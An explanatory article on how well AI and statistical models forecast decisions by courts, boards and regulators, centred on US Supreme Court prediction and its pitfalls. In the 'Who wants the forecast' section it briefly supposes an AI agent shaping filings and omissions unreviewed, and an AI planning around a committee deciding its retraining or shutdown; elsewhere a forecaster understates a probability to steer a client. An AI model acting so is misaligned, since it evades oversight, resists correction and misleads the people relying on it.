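# Can AI predict what courts, regulators and committees will decide, and does that make them easier to manipulate?

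## What is an institutional forecast, and what makes it dual-use?

An institutional forecast is an estimate of what a court, legislature, agency, committee or board will decide. Lawyers make these forecasts for clients, traders for central banks and lobbyists for bills. Scholars have tried to calculate them since the 1940s, often for the votes of US Supreme Court justices, as Stiglitz recounts in *The Predictable Court* (2026). The newest attempts use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These can work directly from briefs and hearing transcripts, whereas most older programs needed a table that researchers had filled in by hand.

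A good forecast helps people plan around a decision, but it might also help someone push the decision their way. People who argue about that risk tend to conflate three claims: that AI can predict a decision, that AI can predict how some action would change the decision, and that somebody has changed a decision with AI's help. A model could predict decisions very well without being able to predict what would change them. Showing that someone has used a model to change a decision requires evidence of what people have done, which accuracy figures don't provide.

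In a hypothetical case, a company has applied to a five-member state board for a licence to open a waste-treatment plant. The board will hold a hearing, vote, and publish its reasons.

### Outcome, votes, reasons and timing

A forecaster can predict the outcome, grant or refuse, or how each member will vote, and can do well on one while getting the other wrong. Suppose the board votes 3–2 to grant the licence, and the forecaster predicted every vote correctly except that of one member of the majority. The forecaster got 80% of the votes right but the outcome wrong. If the board instead votes 5–0 to grant and the forecaster expected 3–2, the outcome forecast is right but only 60% of the vote forecasts are. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it counts votes or cases.

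Forecasting each member's vote is still a sensible way to forecast the outcome. If two members will certainly vote yes, two will certainly vote no and the fifth has a 60% chance of voting yes, then the licence has a 60% chance of approval. The fifth is the pivotal member, whose vote decides the outcome when the others are evenly split. When several votes are uncertain, a forecaster can simulate the vote many times and count how often the licence is approved. Stiglitz uses this method to turn forecasts of justices' votes into forecasts of case outcomes. Members' influence on each other complicates the forecast, because a justice who leans one way may switch after learning where a colleague stands.

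The board's reasons matter as well as its decision. If it refuses because of traffic on the access road, the company can fix the problem, but it may not be able to fix a groundwater problem. Future applicants will also read the reasons to learn what the board wants. Similarly, Stiglitz argues that a legal system needs explanations as well as results because lower courts and people outside the case adjust to the explanations.

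Knowing when a decision will come is useful in itself to a company that is paying rent on an empty site while it waits. The timing can also reveal the outcome, or at least the mood of the court. A divided court may take longer to decide, so Stiglitz kept decision dates out of the model's inputs.

### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

The numbers in this example are invented. Half of all applicants run sound plants and half run weak ones. The board's inspectors can usually tell which is which, so the board licenses 90% of the sound plants and 30% of the weak ones. Among applicants with sound plants, 80% also send in a safety study by an outside consultant, compared with 20% of those with weak plants. The board members never open these studies.

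The plain forecast for an applicant we know nothing else about is 60%. A conditional forecast is the probability of a decision given that some other event happens. Among applicants who send in a study, four in five are sound, so their chance is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. Among those who don't, the same calculation gives 42%. A causal forecast estimates how much an action would itself change the probability. Here sending in a study changes it by zero, because nobody reads the studies. A consultant could correctly quote the 78% and the 42% to the company, but the company would waste its money if it paid for a study to improve its chances.

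*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, describes this as the difference between observing something and doing it. P(grant | study) is the chance of a grant when we observe a study, and P(grant | do(study)) is the chance if we intervene and supply one. The post criticises futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to make decisions by betting on what would follow from each option. In one example, traders bet on what Tesla's share price will be if the company's board fires its chief executive, Elon Musk. That price could be low even if replacing Musk would help the company, because traders may have heard a rumour that the board's chair wants to ruin him. A firing would suggest that the rumour is true, so they would expect more damage to follow.

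In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices can go wrong like this, but only when the decision-maker acts on information that arrives after the market sets a price. The proposed remedies are to announce the time of the decision just beforehand, to let insiders trade, or to decide at random. These seem reasonable for a newly designed market, but they do little for a model that learns from old licensing files, because past applicants chose whether to buy a study knowing things about their plants that the files don't record. Getting from the 78% to the true effect requires something more, such as an experiment that randomly assigns which applicants submit a study, or a good argument that applicants with and without one are otherwise alike.

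A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose new filters would raise the company's chances from 40% to 80%, but the company will buy them only if a published forecast puts its chances at 50% or lower. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the company buys the filters and its chances become 80%. If the forecast is higher, the company doesn't buy them and its chances stay at 40%, so no single number can be correct. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a forecast that causes its own failure self-defeating and one that causes its own success self-fulfilling. They propose conditional forecasts, such as "80% with filters, 40% without", which stays correct whatever the company does after reading it. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the company's choice.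 If the board members also read the forecast and react to it, it can again change the chances it states.

### Keeping score

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of outcomes or votes that a forecaster predicts correctly. It should be compared with the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in general. Suppose a model correctly predicts 70 of 100 licensing decisions, and the board granted 67 of the 100 applications. Always predicting "grant" would have been right 67 times. The model got only three more right, and over 100 cases a gap that small could easily be luck.

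The US Supreme Court poses this problem. It picks most of its own cases, and it tends to pick ones that it suspects a lower court got wrong. It has reversed 71.4% of the decisions it reviewed since 2007, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates (2007-Present)*. For the term that began in October 2024, Stiglitz calculated that always guessing "reverse" would have been right in 73% of cases and for 65% of individual votes. A version of Stiglitz's model that had no access to the oral arguments got 71% of the cases right, slightly worse than always guessing "reverse". It also correctly predicted only three of the 15 cases in which the Court affirmed, which are the ones where a forecast would have been useful.

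Accuracy also ignores confidence, since a forecaster who gives the right answer 51% gets the same credit as one who gives it 99%. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% probability should happen. The idea comes partly from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulated 85 forecasts of rain and found that it rained after only about half of those that gave a probability of 80% or higher. Good calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who gave 67% for every licence application would be perfectly calibrated over those 100 decisions but would not tell any applicant how its chances differed from the others'.

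The Brier score rewards both calibration and the willingness to tell cases apart. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't, so one miss at 80% adds as much to the total error as sixteen hits. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains that Brier's original version added the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score for a yes-or-no event, so it helps to check which scale a study uses.

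A Brier score should also be compared with the base rate. Stiglitz reports a score of 0.17 for individual votes, compared with 0.35 for a forecaster who predicts reversal with certainty on every vote. That benchmark is easy to beat. Someone who knew only the base rate and said 65% each time would have scored about 0.23. The improvement from 0.23 to 0.17 is real, but much smaller than the halving from 0.35.

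Forecasters like the Brier score because they can expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is 80%, saying 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, where lower is better, while saying either 60% or 100% gives 0.20. Boeken and colleagues prove that scores of this family lose this guarantee once forecasts affect outcomes, even when the forecasts are conditional. In the waste plant example, an honest forecast of 80% with filters has an expected score of 0.16, and an honest forecast of 40% without them has one of 0.24, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would prefer the company to buy the filters. The forecaster might bring that about by understating the plant's chances without filters, and if the company did buy them, nobody would find out that the figure was too low.

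All of these measures rely on the forecaster not already having the answer. Leakage is information about the outcome that reaches the model before it makes its prediction. The danger is greatest when researchers test a model on past decisions, which they often do because waiting for new ones is slow. If the model's training text runs to June, it may include news of a licence that the board granted in March. The text need not mention the licence. As *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains, anything written after the forecast date, such as a local story about trucks arriving at the new plant, can carry traces of what happened.

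Search engines also leak later information, even with a date filter on. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6", limited to results from before 2020, that returned an article on how the Electoral College works. That result is relevant only because of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Such leaks can greatly improve a model's score. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), where lower scores are better, a model scored 0.24 with clean documents, barely better than answering 50% to every question, and 0.108 with documents that gave the answer away. The choice of questions can also leak information, since a researcher who draws them from later news reports already knows which events turned out to be worth asking about. Researchers need separate tests to detect these leaks.

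### Who wants the forecast

The classic statement of why people want to predict courts comes from *The Path of the Law*, an 1897 address by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. Holmes said that people pay lawyers because judges command the force of the state, and people want to know when it might be used against them. On this view, the law is just the "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Holmes had sketched the idea in earlier writings, as *The Descending Trail* (1997) points out, but the 1897 version is the one that lasted. Its central figure is the "bad man", who doesn't care about right and wrong but wants to stay out of jail, and who has as much reason as a good man to want an accurate forecast.

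Holmes thought a legal forecast should leave out facts that won't affect the ruling. A lawyer doesn't mention that the client wore a white hat when signing the contract, because the court will act the same way with or without the hat. Holmes also thought that a ruling depends on a judgment about competing policies as well as formal logic, and that the judge may not have put this judgment into words or even noticed it. If that is right, a forecaster has to study the judges as well as the rules.

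The theory that law is only a prediction of what courts will do has had critics almost from the start. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that many people accept rules and use them as guides to conduct, which is different from predicting penalties. Stiglitz adds that if law is only what we can predict, then poor predictions leave us with less law, which seems odd. People want forecasts of legal decisions even if these objections are right.

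The good man and the bad man want the same forecast, and this is most of what "dual-use" means here. A dual-use capability is a skill that serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. What differs between users is the choice that the forecast feeds into, and Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), have a neat way of describing it. Someone who sees clouds and wonders about taking an umbrella needs only the chance of rain. Someone in a drought who is thinking of paying for a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. If π is the payoff, x the action and Y the outcome, then

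dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂x)

The first term is the value of the action given the outcome, so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂x, the effect of the action on the outcome, which requires a causal estimate. Carrying an umbrella has no effect on rain, so the second term is zero in that case.

A party that wants to comply or settle has an umbrella problem. The waste company may want to know whether to lease trucks, or whether to redesign the plant before applying. In a lawsuit, two sides that expect the same result can settle on roughly those terms and save the cost of a trial. Courts sometimes encourage this. Stiglitz notes that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. began announcing earlier which judges would hear a case, hoping that better predictions would mean fewer cases to hear.

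A party that wants to steer the decision has a rain-dance problem, because it needs to know which actions would change the outcome. It might ask which argument would win over the pivotal member, or whether hiring the chair's former aide would help. The security writer Schneier (2016) guessed in *Malicious AI* that the real use of verdict prediction would be for well-paid defence teams to test their tactics. Testing tactics is not sinister in itself, since an advocate's job is to persuade the decision-maker openly. The worry is about deception, improper pressure, and a tool that only rich litigants can afford. Even a plain forecast can help a party trying to steer decisions, because it shows which ones are close enough to be worth the effort.

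The last user is an AI system planning for itself. Suppose the company gives its application to an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and tells it to get the licence. The agent's forecasts of the board could then shape what it files, whom it contacts and what it leaves out, without anyone reviewing those forecasts. The stakes are higher if the committee is ruling on the AI system itself, such as whether to release it, retrain it or switch it off. Planning around that committee would draw on situational awareness, which is an AI system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its ability to act on that knowledge. A system could be good at such forecasts without having any tendency to use them this way.

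## How well can AI predict the US Supreme Court?

The best published model correctly predicted 82% of the cases in the Supreme Court term that began in October 2024, compared with 73% for always guessing that the Court would reverse the lower court. Older models did about as well as that guess on the same term. The best model's advantage may come from using the details of each case, or mostly from using patterns in which justices usually vote together.

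The Court is hard to predict, partly because it now decides only 50 to 60 argued cases a term, which gives a model little data to learn from. Many of those cases reach it because two precedents or two laws conflict. Stiglitz adds that the Court makes law as well as following it, so even someone with perfect knowledge of existing law could only partly predict its decisions. Past votes also become less useful for prediction as justices retire and political disputes change.

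### Models built on tables of facts

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, published in 2004, began the modern work on predicting the Court. Theodore Ruger and three colleagues tested a statistical model against legal experts for the term that began in October 2002. According to Stiglitz, the model used six facts about each case: the appeals court it came from, the area of law, the type of party appealing, the type of party on the other side, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the appeal made a constitutional claim. The model was a classification tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions to reach a predicted vote. The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers. Each forecast only cases in their own field, before the oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question each side's lawyer.

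The model predicted about 75% of the cases correctly and the experts 59%. Both got 67–68% of individual justices' votes right, so the experts must have made more of their mistakes on votes that decided the outcome. The 59% is an average over individual experts. When the researchers used the experts' majority prediction for each case, their score rose to 66%, which closes nearly half the gap.

The model had a great advantage in the contest because the same nine justices had sat together since 1994. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, objected that a model built for one fixed bench can't be used when a justice retires or sits out a case, and they wanted one that would work for any term in the Court's history. They used the Supreme Court Database, in which scholars have recorded up to 240 facts about each case by hand.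 From it they took facts like those Ruger used, and added others such as the reason the Court gave for taking the case, each justice's past rate of voting to reverse, and how far the justice's usual politics were from those of the lower court's ruling.

Katz and colleagues fed these into a random forest, which builds many classification trees on random portions of the data and averages their predictions. For each term from 1816 to 2015, they trained the model only on earlier terms. It correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9% of more than 240,000 votes. By their count, the Court affirmed (left the lower court's judgment in place) in about 60% of those cases, so the model was about ten percentage points more accurate than always guessing "affirm", the best single guess for the whole period. Over the most recent century, it beat a stronger baseline, a simple rule that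 the researchers had tuned with hindsight, by nearly 5%.

One of the model's inputs was the time since oral argument. Quick decisions tend to be unanimous. In each of the three terms before the study, nearly all of the ten fastest were 9–0. The researchers argue that this input is fair because a forecaster can update a prediction each week while waiting for the ruling. That is reasonable, but the input doesn't help a party that has to decide before the argument whether to settle.

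*DRAssist* (2025) describes a higher score, from a model by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo that got 83% of individual votes right by predicting each justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case. This isn't a forecast, because anyone who has those eight votes usually knows who won. The result does show how strongly the justices' votes are correlated.

In 2019 Aaron Kaufman, Peter Kraft and Maya Sen added information about what happened at oral argument. They used boosted decision trees, a method that builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. They reported predicting 74% of cases correctly for the years 2005 to 2015, but they tested the model by standard cross-validation, which randomly splits the cases into a training group and a test group. If the justices were unusually hostile to the government in one term, the model could learn this from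 some of that term's cases and use it to predict the others. A forecaster in October can't do that because the Court hasn't decided any of the term's cases yet. Stiglitz warns that testing this way can inflate a score, and so trains only on terms that ended before the test begins. It is unclear how much of the 74% is due to the testing method.

### The human crowd

Meanwhile, people were predicting more accurately than Ruger's experts had. In 2009 Josh Blackman, one of the three researchers behind the two-century model, started FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which anyone can predict the justices' votes. It opened its 17th season in October 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Oyez! Oyez! Oyez! The October Term 2025 of FantasySCOTUS* (2025). In the previous term its players, taken together, got about 80% of votes and 76% of cases right.

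These players choose to take part, and they have more information than the 2002 experts did. They can listen to the argument, read the commentary, notice that a decision is taking a long time, and change their prediction until just before the ruling. Blackman recalls in *Justice Alito*, an April 2026 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, that the best players got up to 85% of cases right, compared with about 70% for the algorithm he and his colleagues had built.

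The same post says that interest in the league has faded, partly because the newer appointees have made the Court easier to predict. Blackman also thinks AI has "completely obliterated" both the league and the old algorithm, since an AI agent can now do in moments what used to take hours of coding by hand. He is surely right that AI is more convenient, but the record on accuracy is more mixed, since the crowd still predicts individual votes better than the best published model.

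### The Experience Model

Early attempts to predict the Court's decisions with language models had modest success. *Blind Judgement* trained a separate GPT model on the written opinions of each of the nine justices who sat around 2015, then had the models decide 96 real cases. The simulated court did better than chance, but so does always guessing that the Court will reverse the lower court.

Stiglitz's Experience Model is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose language model whose weights anyone can download, trained further on the justices' votes. The data cover about a thousand decisions and nine thousand votes since 2010, when Justice Elena Kagan joined the Court. For each case, Stiglitz collected the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of the argument. The useful signals would have been hard for the model to pick out from all that text, so other language models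 first condensed it into a structured file. The file records the legal issues and what each possible rule would mean for other institutions. It also records how often each justice questioned each side, how hostile the questions were, and who interrupted whom.

For each case, the model separately estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse. A set of 10,000 simulated votes then turns these probabilities into a case outcome. The simulation accounts for justices' tendency to vote together, because treating their nine votes as independent would produce too few lopsided results.

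Stiglitz trained the model on the terms from 2010 to 2023 and tested it on the 2024 term. The older models, rebuilt and run on that same term, allow a direct comparison:

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Ruger's model, adapted | 68% | 72% |
| Katz and colleagues' model | 68% | 75% |
| The same, using only facts known at argument | 68% | 73% |
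| Experience Model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 80% | 76% |

On case outcomes, the older models were barely more accurate than always guessing "reverse". The Experience Model got 46 of 56 cases right, while always guessing "reverse" would have got 41. It correctly predicted 39 of the 41 reversals but only seven of the 15 affirmances. When it predicted that the Court would affirm, it was right seven times out of nine.

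The model's lead over the crowd is smaller than 82% against 76% suggests. In the 54 cases that Stiglitz breaks down by the size of the majority, the model got 44 right and the crowd 42, a lead of only two cases in one term. However, the model had less information than the crowd, because it had to make its predictions when the argument ended and had no access to press coverage.

The model predicted more case outcomes correctly than the crowd did, even though it got more of the justices' individual votes wrong. This was possible because, as with the licensing board, many mistakes about individual votes don't change the predicted outcome, and the crowd's mistakes changed it more often than the model's did.

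The model's stated probabilities for individual votes were off by about six percentage points on average, and when it gave a case outcome a probability of at least 75%, it was always right. Most cases were less certain. The probabilities of reversal clustered somewhat above 50%, averaged about 65%, and were rarely close to zero. This roughly fits the 1984 argument by the legal economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein that parties settle disputes with an obvious winner, which leaves the courts with the close ones. The Supreme Court's own choice of cases then tilts the odds towards reversal. If that is right, part of the remaining error comes from how close the cases are, and a better model may not be able to remove it.

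The base model can't have been trained on the rulings, because Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the term began. The greater risk is that Stiglitz used frontier language models to condense the briefs. If one of those had been trained on text about a ruling, its summary of what was at stake might have hinted at the result. Forecasts made before the rulings would rule out this problem, and Stiglitz has been posting them for the 2025 term.

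### What the oral argument adds

Scholars have long suspected that oral argument is mostly a formality, but the justices disagree. Chief Justice John Roberts counted the questions in a sample of 28 cases and found that the side asked more of them lost 86% of the time. That doesn't establish how much oral argument adds to a forecast, because a good forecaster might have picked most of the same losers from the briefs.

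Stiglitz tested this with the second version of the model, which was trained without the transcripts. Its accuracy was 11 percentage points lower on cases and four points lower on votes. Nearly all of the drop came from failing to predict when the Court or a justice would affirm. The model correctly predicted 61% of the votes to affirm with the transcripts, but only 30% without them. Without strong evidence about a case, the model predicts a reversal, because the Court usually reverses. Hostile questions to the party bringing the appeal can shift that prediction towards affirming.

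The benefit of adding oral argument transcripts varied greatly between justices. Accuracy rose by ten points or more for Sonia Sotomayor, Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch. It hardly changed for Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas, Amy Coney Barrett and Brett Kavanaugh, and for some of them it fell slightly. The model predicted only about 55% of Gorsuch's votes correctly from the written materials alone, and adding the transcripts raised this to 70%. Stiglitz suggests that Gorsuch's legal views are too intricate for the model to infer from the written materials, whereas Sotomayor and Jackson reveal their leanings in their questions. The transcripts helped most in cases about criminal procedure, free speech, due process and unions.

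None of this shows that oral argument changes votes. A justice who made up their mind while reading the briefs will ask questions that reveal it, and a model can learn from those questions even if the lawyers' answers make no difference. Whether the answers change votes doesn't matter to a forecaster, but it matters a great deal to a lawyer preparing an argument, and comparing the two models can't settle the question.

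Predictions based on the justices' remarks at oral argument can also be wrong. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) compares press reports written after three arguments with the Court's later decisions. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, about the Voting Rights Act, reporters correctly identified which way the conservative majority was leaning. In *Trump v. Barbara*, about birthright citizenship, they recognized that the administration would probably lose, but not which justices would vote together against it. In *Chatrie v. United States*, about police access to phone location records, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to side with the police, but the Court ruled the other way.

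### Hard justices, hard subjects and the easy month of June

The Experience Model was most accurate for the two most liberal justices, Sotomayor and Jackson, with 86% of their votes predicted correctly. It correctly predicted 77% of Roberts's votes, 74% of Kavanaugh's, 71% of Kagan's, 70% of Barrett's, Thomas's and Gorsuch's, and 67% of Alito's. These figures are based on about 56 votes per justice, so only the larger differences mean much.

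The most liberal justices' votes are easy to predict, but the most conservative justices' votes are not. If votes followed ideology alone, both groups would be easier to predict than the justices in the middle. Stiglitz gives two examples of wrong predictions. In *Thompson v. United States*, a man had been convicted of making false statements to a federal agency. The model predicted that Alito and Thomas would uphold the conviction, as they often do in criminal cases. They voted to overturn it because the statute covers "false" statements and the lower court had applied it to misleading ones. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the model predicted that the same two justices would side with websites challenging a Texas law that requires age checks for sexual content. Both have often used the First Amendment against regulation, but they voted to uphold this law.

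The way the Court chooses its cases may be a simpler explanation. Six of the nine justices are conservative, and they have most of the say over what the Court hears. The hard cases they take often divide conservatives. When the Court rejected Texas's challenge to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission decision, Kavanaugh wrote the majority opinion, which held that Texas had no right to bring the case. Alito and Thomas dissented and would have ruled against the agency. Knowing that a justice is conservative doesn't help much in predicting their vote in a case like that.

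The model's accuracy also varied by subject. It got all eight civil rights cases right, 11 of 12 on the powers of the courts, 12 of 16 on economic activity, and only six of ten on criminal procedure. Stiglitz suggests that judges may have more discretion in criminal procedure, which would be troubling because defendants can lose their liberty. Another possible explanation is that the criminal cases that reach the Court are unusual, because defendants facing prison have good reason to pursue long shots that a company would drop. Ten cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

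The model's accuracy by month is the result that most helps to explain its success. The model was most accurate on cases decided in June, at the end of the term, when the Court tends to release its most controversial decisions, which one might expect to be the hardest to predict. It got 90% of the June cases right, compared with 67% of those decided from March to May. It had no access to the dates, so it wasn't using the timing as a clue.

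The results by size of majority show the same pattern. Cases decided 6–3 were among the most predictable, with 86% of votes predicted correctly, compared with 75% in unanimous cases and 66% in those decided 7–2. Many of the 6–3 decisions split the Court along its usual ideological line, so a model that can identify the justices on each side will do well on them. A June decision that divides the country can still be easy to predict. The cases the model predicted poorly were more often technical disputes about a statute or a court's jurisdiction, on which the justices had no established voting blocs.

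### How much of the accuracy is ideology?

Most people who want a forecast will ask a chatbot rather than train a model on nine thousand votes. Stiglitz cites a 2026 study by Amit Haim and colleagues, *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?*, which tested various general-purpose models on the term that began in October 2023. The models predicted between 76% and 82% of cases correctly, slightly behind the human crowd for that term. The best of them matched the Experience Model's score with no special training, although on different cases. The term ended in the summer of 2024, so any model trained after that may have scored higher because its training data included the outcomes.

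In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to predict every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before that term opened, so there was less room for such leakage. Some of the forecasts were surprisingly accurate, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures made the models look better than they were. Much of the accuracy on individual votes came from the Court's ordinary ideological line-up and owed little to analysis of the case.

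A made-up forecaster shows how this can happen. It uses no legal information and predicts in every case that the six conservative justices will vote one way and the three liberals the other. If it always gets the conservatives' direction right, it predicts all nine votes correctly when the Court splits 6–3 along that line. When the Court is unanimous, it gets six of the nine votes right and still names the correct winner. Over a term made up equally of these two kinds of case, it would score 83% on votes and 100% on outcomes, despite wrongly predicting an ideological split in half the cases.

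The real models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, often technical grounds. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes the same error in a smaller test on the previous term. A popular AI model, given the briefs from each case, predicted that 21% of the decisions would be unanimous and 42% would be 6–3. In fact, 42% were unanimous and 15% were 6–3. A party misled into expecting a 6–3 loss on ideology may put too little work into the technical argument that could win all nine votes.

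The same criticism must apply in part to the Experience Model, given how well it predicts 6–3 decisions and those issued in June. But the transcripts improved its forecasts a good deal, and they contain information about the particular case that no ideological ranking has. Scoring a model against a baseline that uses only ideology would show how much accuracy the model adds. That baseline is much harder to beat than one that always predicts "reverse".

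Feldman's study of the 2025 term, which covers 56 signed decisions and 495 votes, includes simple forecasts against which a language model can be judged. Some use Martin–Quinn scores, which place each justice on a left–right scale according to past votes. Others use simple counts from the oral argument, such as how many words the justices directed at each side. Feldman also combines the two methods, and compares all the forecasts with always picking the petitioner, the party that brought the appeal, who has historically won at least 66% of the time. Anyone with a spreadsheet can produce these forecasts. If a language model can't beat them, its predictions are not evidence that it understands the law in the case, however good its explanation sounds.

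Researchers can also test AI prediction without revealing who the justice is. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 110 past cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. When first given only the facts and the legal question, the models gave the majority's answer 91% of the time. That figure may overstate their ability to forecast, because the cases were all decided by June 2025 and the models may have learned the answers in training.

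For the next, more useful test, the researchers profiled each justice's legal philosophy from earlier opinions. Each profile had 14 entries on matters such as whether the justice leans towards natural law, which ties law to morality, or towards positivism, which doesn't. The researchers gave the models an unnamed profile and asked how that justice would answer the question in the case. Every case appeared twice, once with a justice from the majority and once with a dissenter, so a model that ignored the profile would score exactly 50%. The models averaged 62%, with 83% for justices in the majority but only 41% for dissenters. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 71% overall.

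The models could make some use of a justice's philosophy, but it often didn't change their answer. These cases all divided the Court, which makes them harder to predict than average. Even so, 62% is far below the scores that models get when they are given the justice's name. Some of that difference probably comes from the ideological line-up again, since the name indicates which side a justice is usually on.

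The choice of cases also affects these results. The Economist's SCOTUSbot experiment asks language models about the Court's headline cases. For the 2025 term, The Economist worked with Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, whose *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited people to compete against the models on several of the most consequential cases. Headline cases are a poor sample of the Court's work. Many will be the controversial June decisions that the Experience Model predicted most accurately, and they are also where Stillwell and Harrington found the most false predictions of an ideological split. A model's score on these cases is therefore weak evidence of how well it would predict a dispute over arbitration or tax.

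### A worked example: *Chatrie v. United States*

Three sets of predictions about *Chatrie* were public before the Court decided it, which makes it a useful case for comparing forecasts with the ruling. In 2019 police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to hand over location data for phones that had been near the bank. Google first supplied anonymous records for everyone in the area. Officers then narrowed the list and asked for more data, and finally for names, without going back to a judge at either step. The names Google gave them included Okello Chatrie's.

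The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the Court had already held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police carry out a search when they get days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company. The main question in the geofence case was whether getting a few hours of data was also a search. The lower courts gave no clear indication of the answer. The appeals court split 7–7 on that question, yet 14 of its 15 judges voted to let the prosecution keep its evidence, many of them because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith.

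National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes a test of three commercial legal AI platforms, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, after the Supreme Court had heard the argument. It published the results on 17 June, 12 days before the ruling. Each platform received the main briefs, part of the case record and the transcript of the argument, with a single prompt to act as the Court, predict and explain each justice's vote, and write a majority opinion. Each had one attempt, and the article doesn't identify which platform produced which forecast.

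All three predicted that Chatrie would win. Two predicted a 5–4 majority of Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch and Jackson. The third predicted 7–2, adding Kavanaugh and Barrett.

Chatrie did win, by 6–3. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, Kagan wrote the majority opinion, and Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson joined it. Gorsuch agreed with the result for separate reasons. Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented. Each platform predicted eight of the nine votes correctly. The first two were wrong about Kavanaugh, and the third was wrong about Barrett.

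The platforms' predictions of individual votes are more impressive than their prediction of the winner, which always guessing "reverse" would also have got right. A forecaster who assigned the three liberals to Chatrie and the six conservatives to the government would have got six votes right and the winner wrong. The platforms also did better than the reporters who thought the Court was leaning towards the police. At least in this case, then, they drew on more than the usual liberal-conservative split. Some of the reasons they gave for individual votes were also right. All three predicted that Gorsuch would treat the location records as Chatrie's property, which he did, and that Alito would rely on the officers' good faith, which was part of his dissent. Gorsuch had set out the property theory years earlier in *Carpenter*, so a system familiar with that opinion had a good clue.

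The platforms were less successful at predicting what the Court would decide. They predicted a reversal, but in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) the Supreme Court vacated the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. Studies that sort rulings into "affirm" and "reverse" would probably count the prediction as correct, because the lower court's judgment didn't stand. But vacating a judgment only cancels it so that the lower court can decide again, and Chatrie could still lose there.

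The forecasts had also suggested that the Court would require more supervision by judges over the later steps of a geofence warrant. The majority held only that getting the data was a search, and left the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was valid. Only Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have gone on to find it invalid. A technology company that rewrote its procedures for those later steps because of the forecasts would have prepared for a ruling the Court did not make.

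## Do the results hold in other courts?

Most of the high accuracy figures published for other courts come from models that were given documents the court wrote after deciding the case, so they don't measure how well the models forecast. When researchers use only documents from before the decision, accuracy drops sharply, and in one test it fell below the base rate.

### The European Court of Human Rights

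The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has broken the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that protects civil and political liberties. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues trained a model on the text of 584 cases about inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. The model counted words and short phrases and learned which ones went with each result. It scored 79%. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50%, because the Court had found a violation in exactly half of the cases.

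The researchers had removed the part of each judgment that announces the result, but the rest of the text could still reveal it. An applicant sends in a complaint, and if it survives the first checks, the Court may send a summary to the government and ask for a reply. The judges consider both sides, decide, and issue a judgment that includes an account of the facts. The Court knows who has won when it publishes that account, so it may have left out facts that turned out not to matter, added others that came up during the case, and described events in a way that fits its conclusion. A model trained on these accounts can learn how the Court writes when it is about to find a violation. An applicant who wants a forecast can't give the model an account like this, because it doesn't exist until the case is over.

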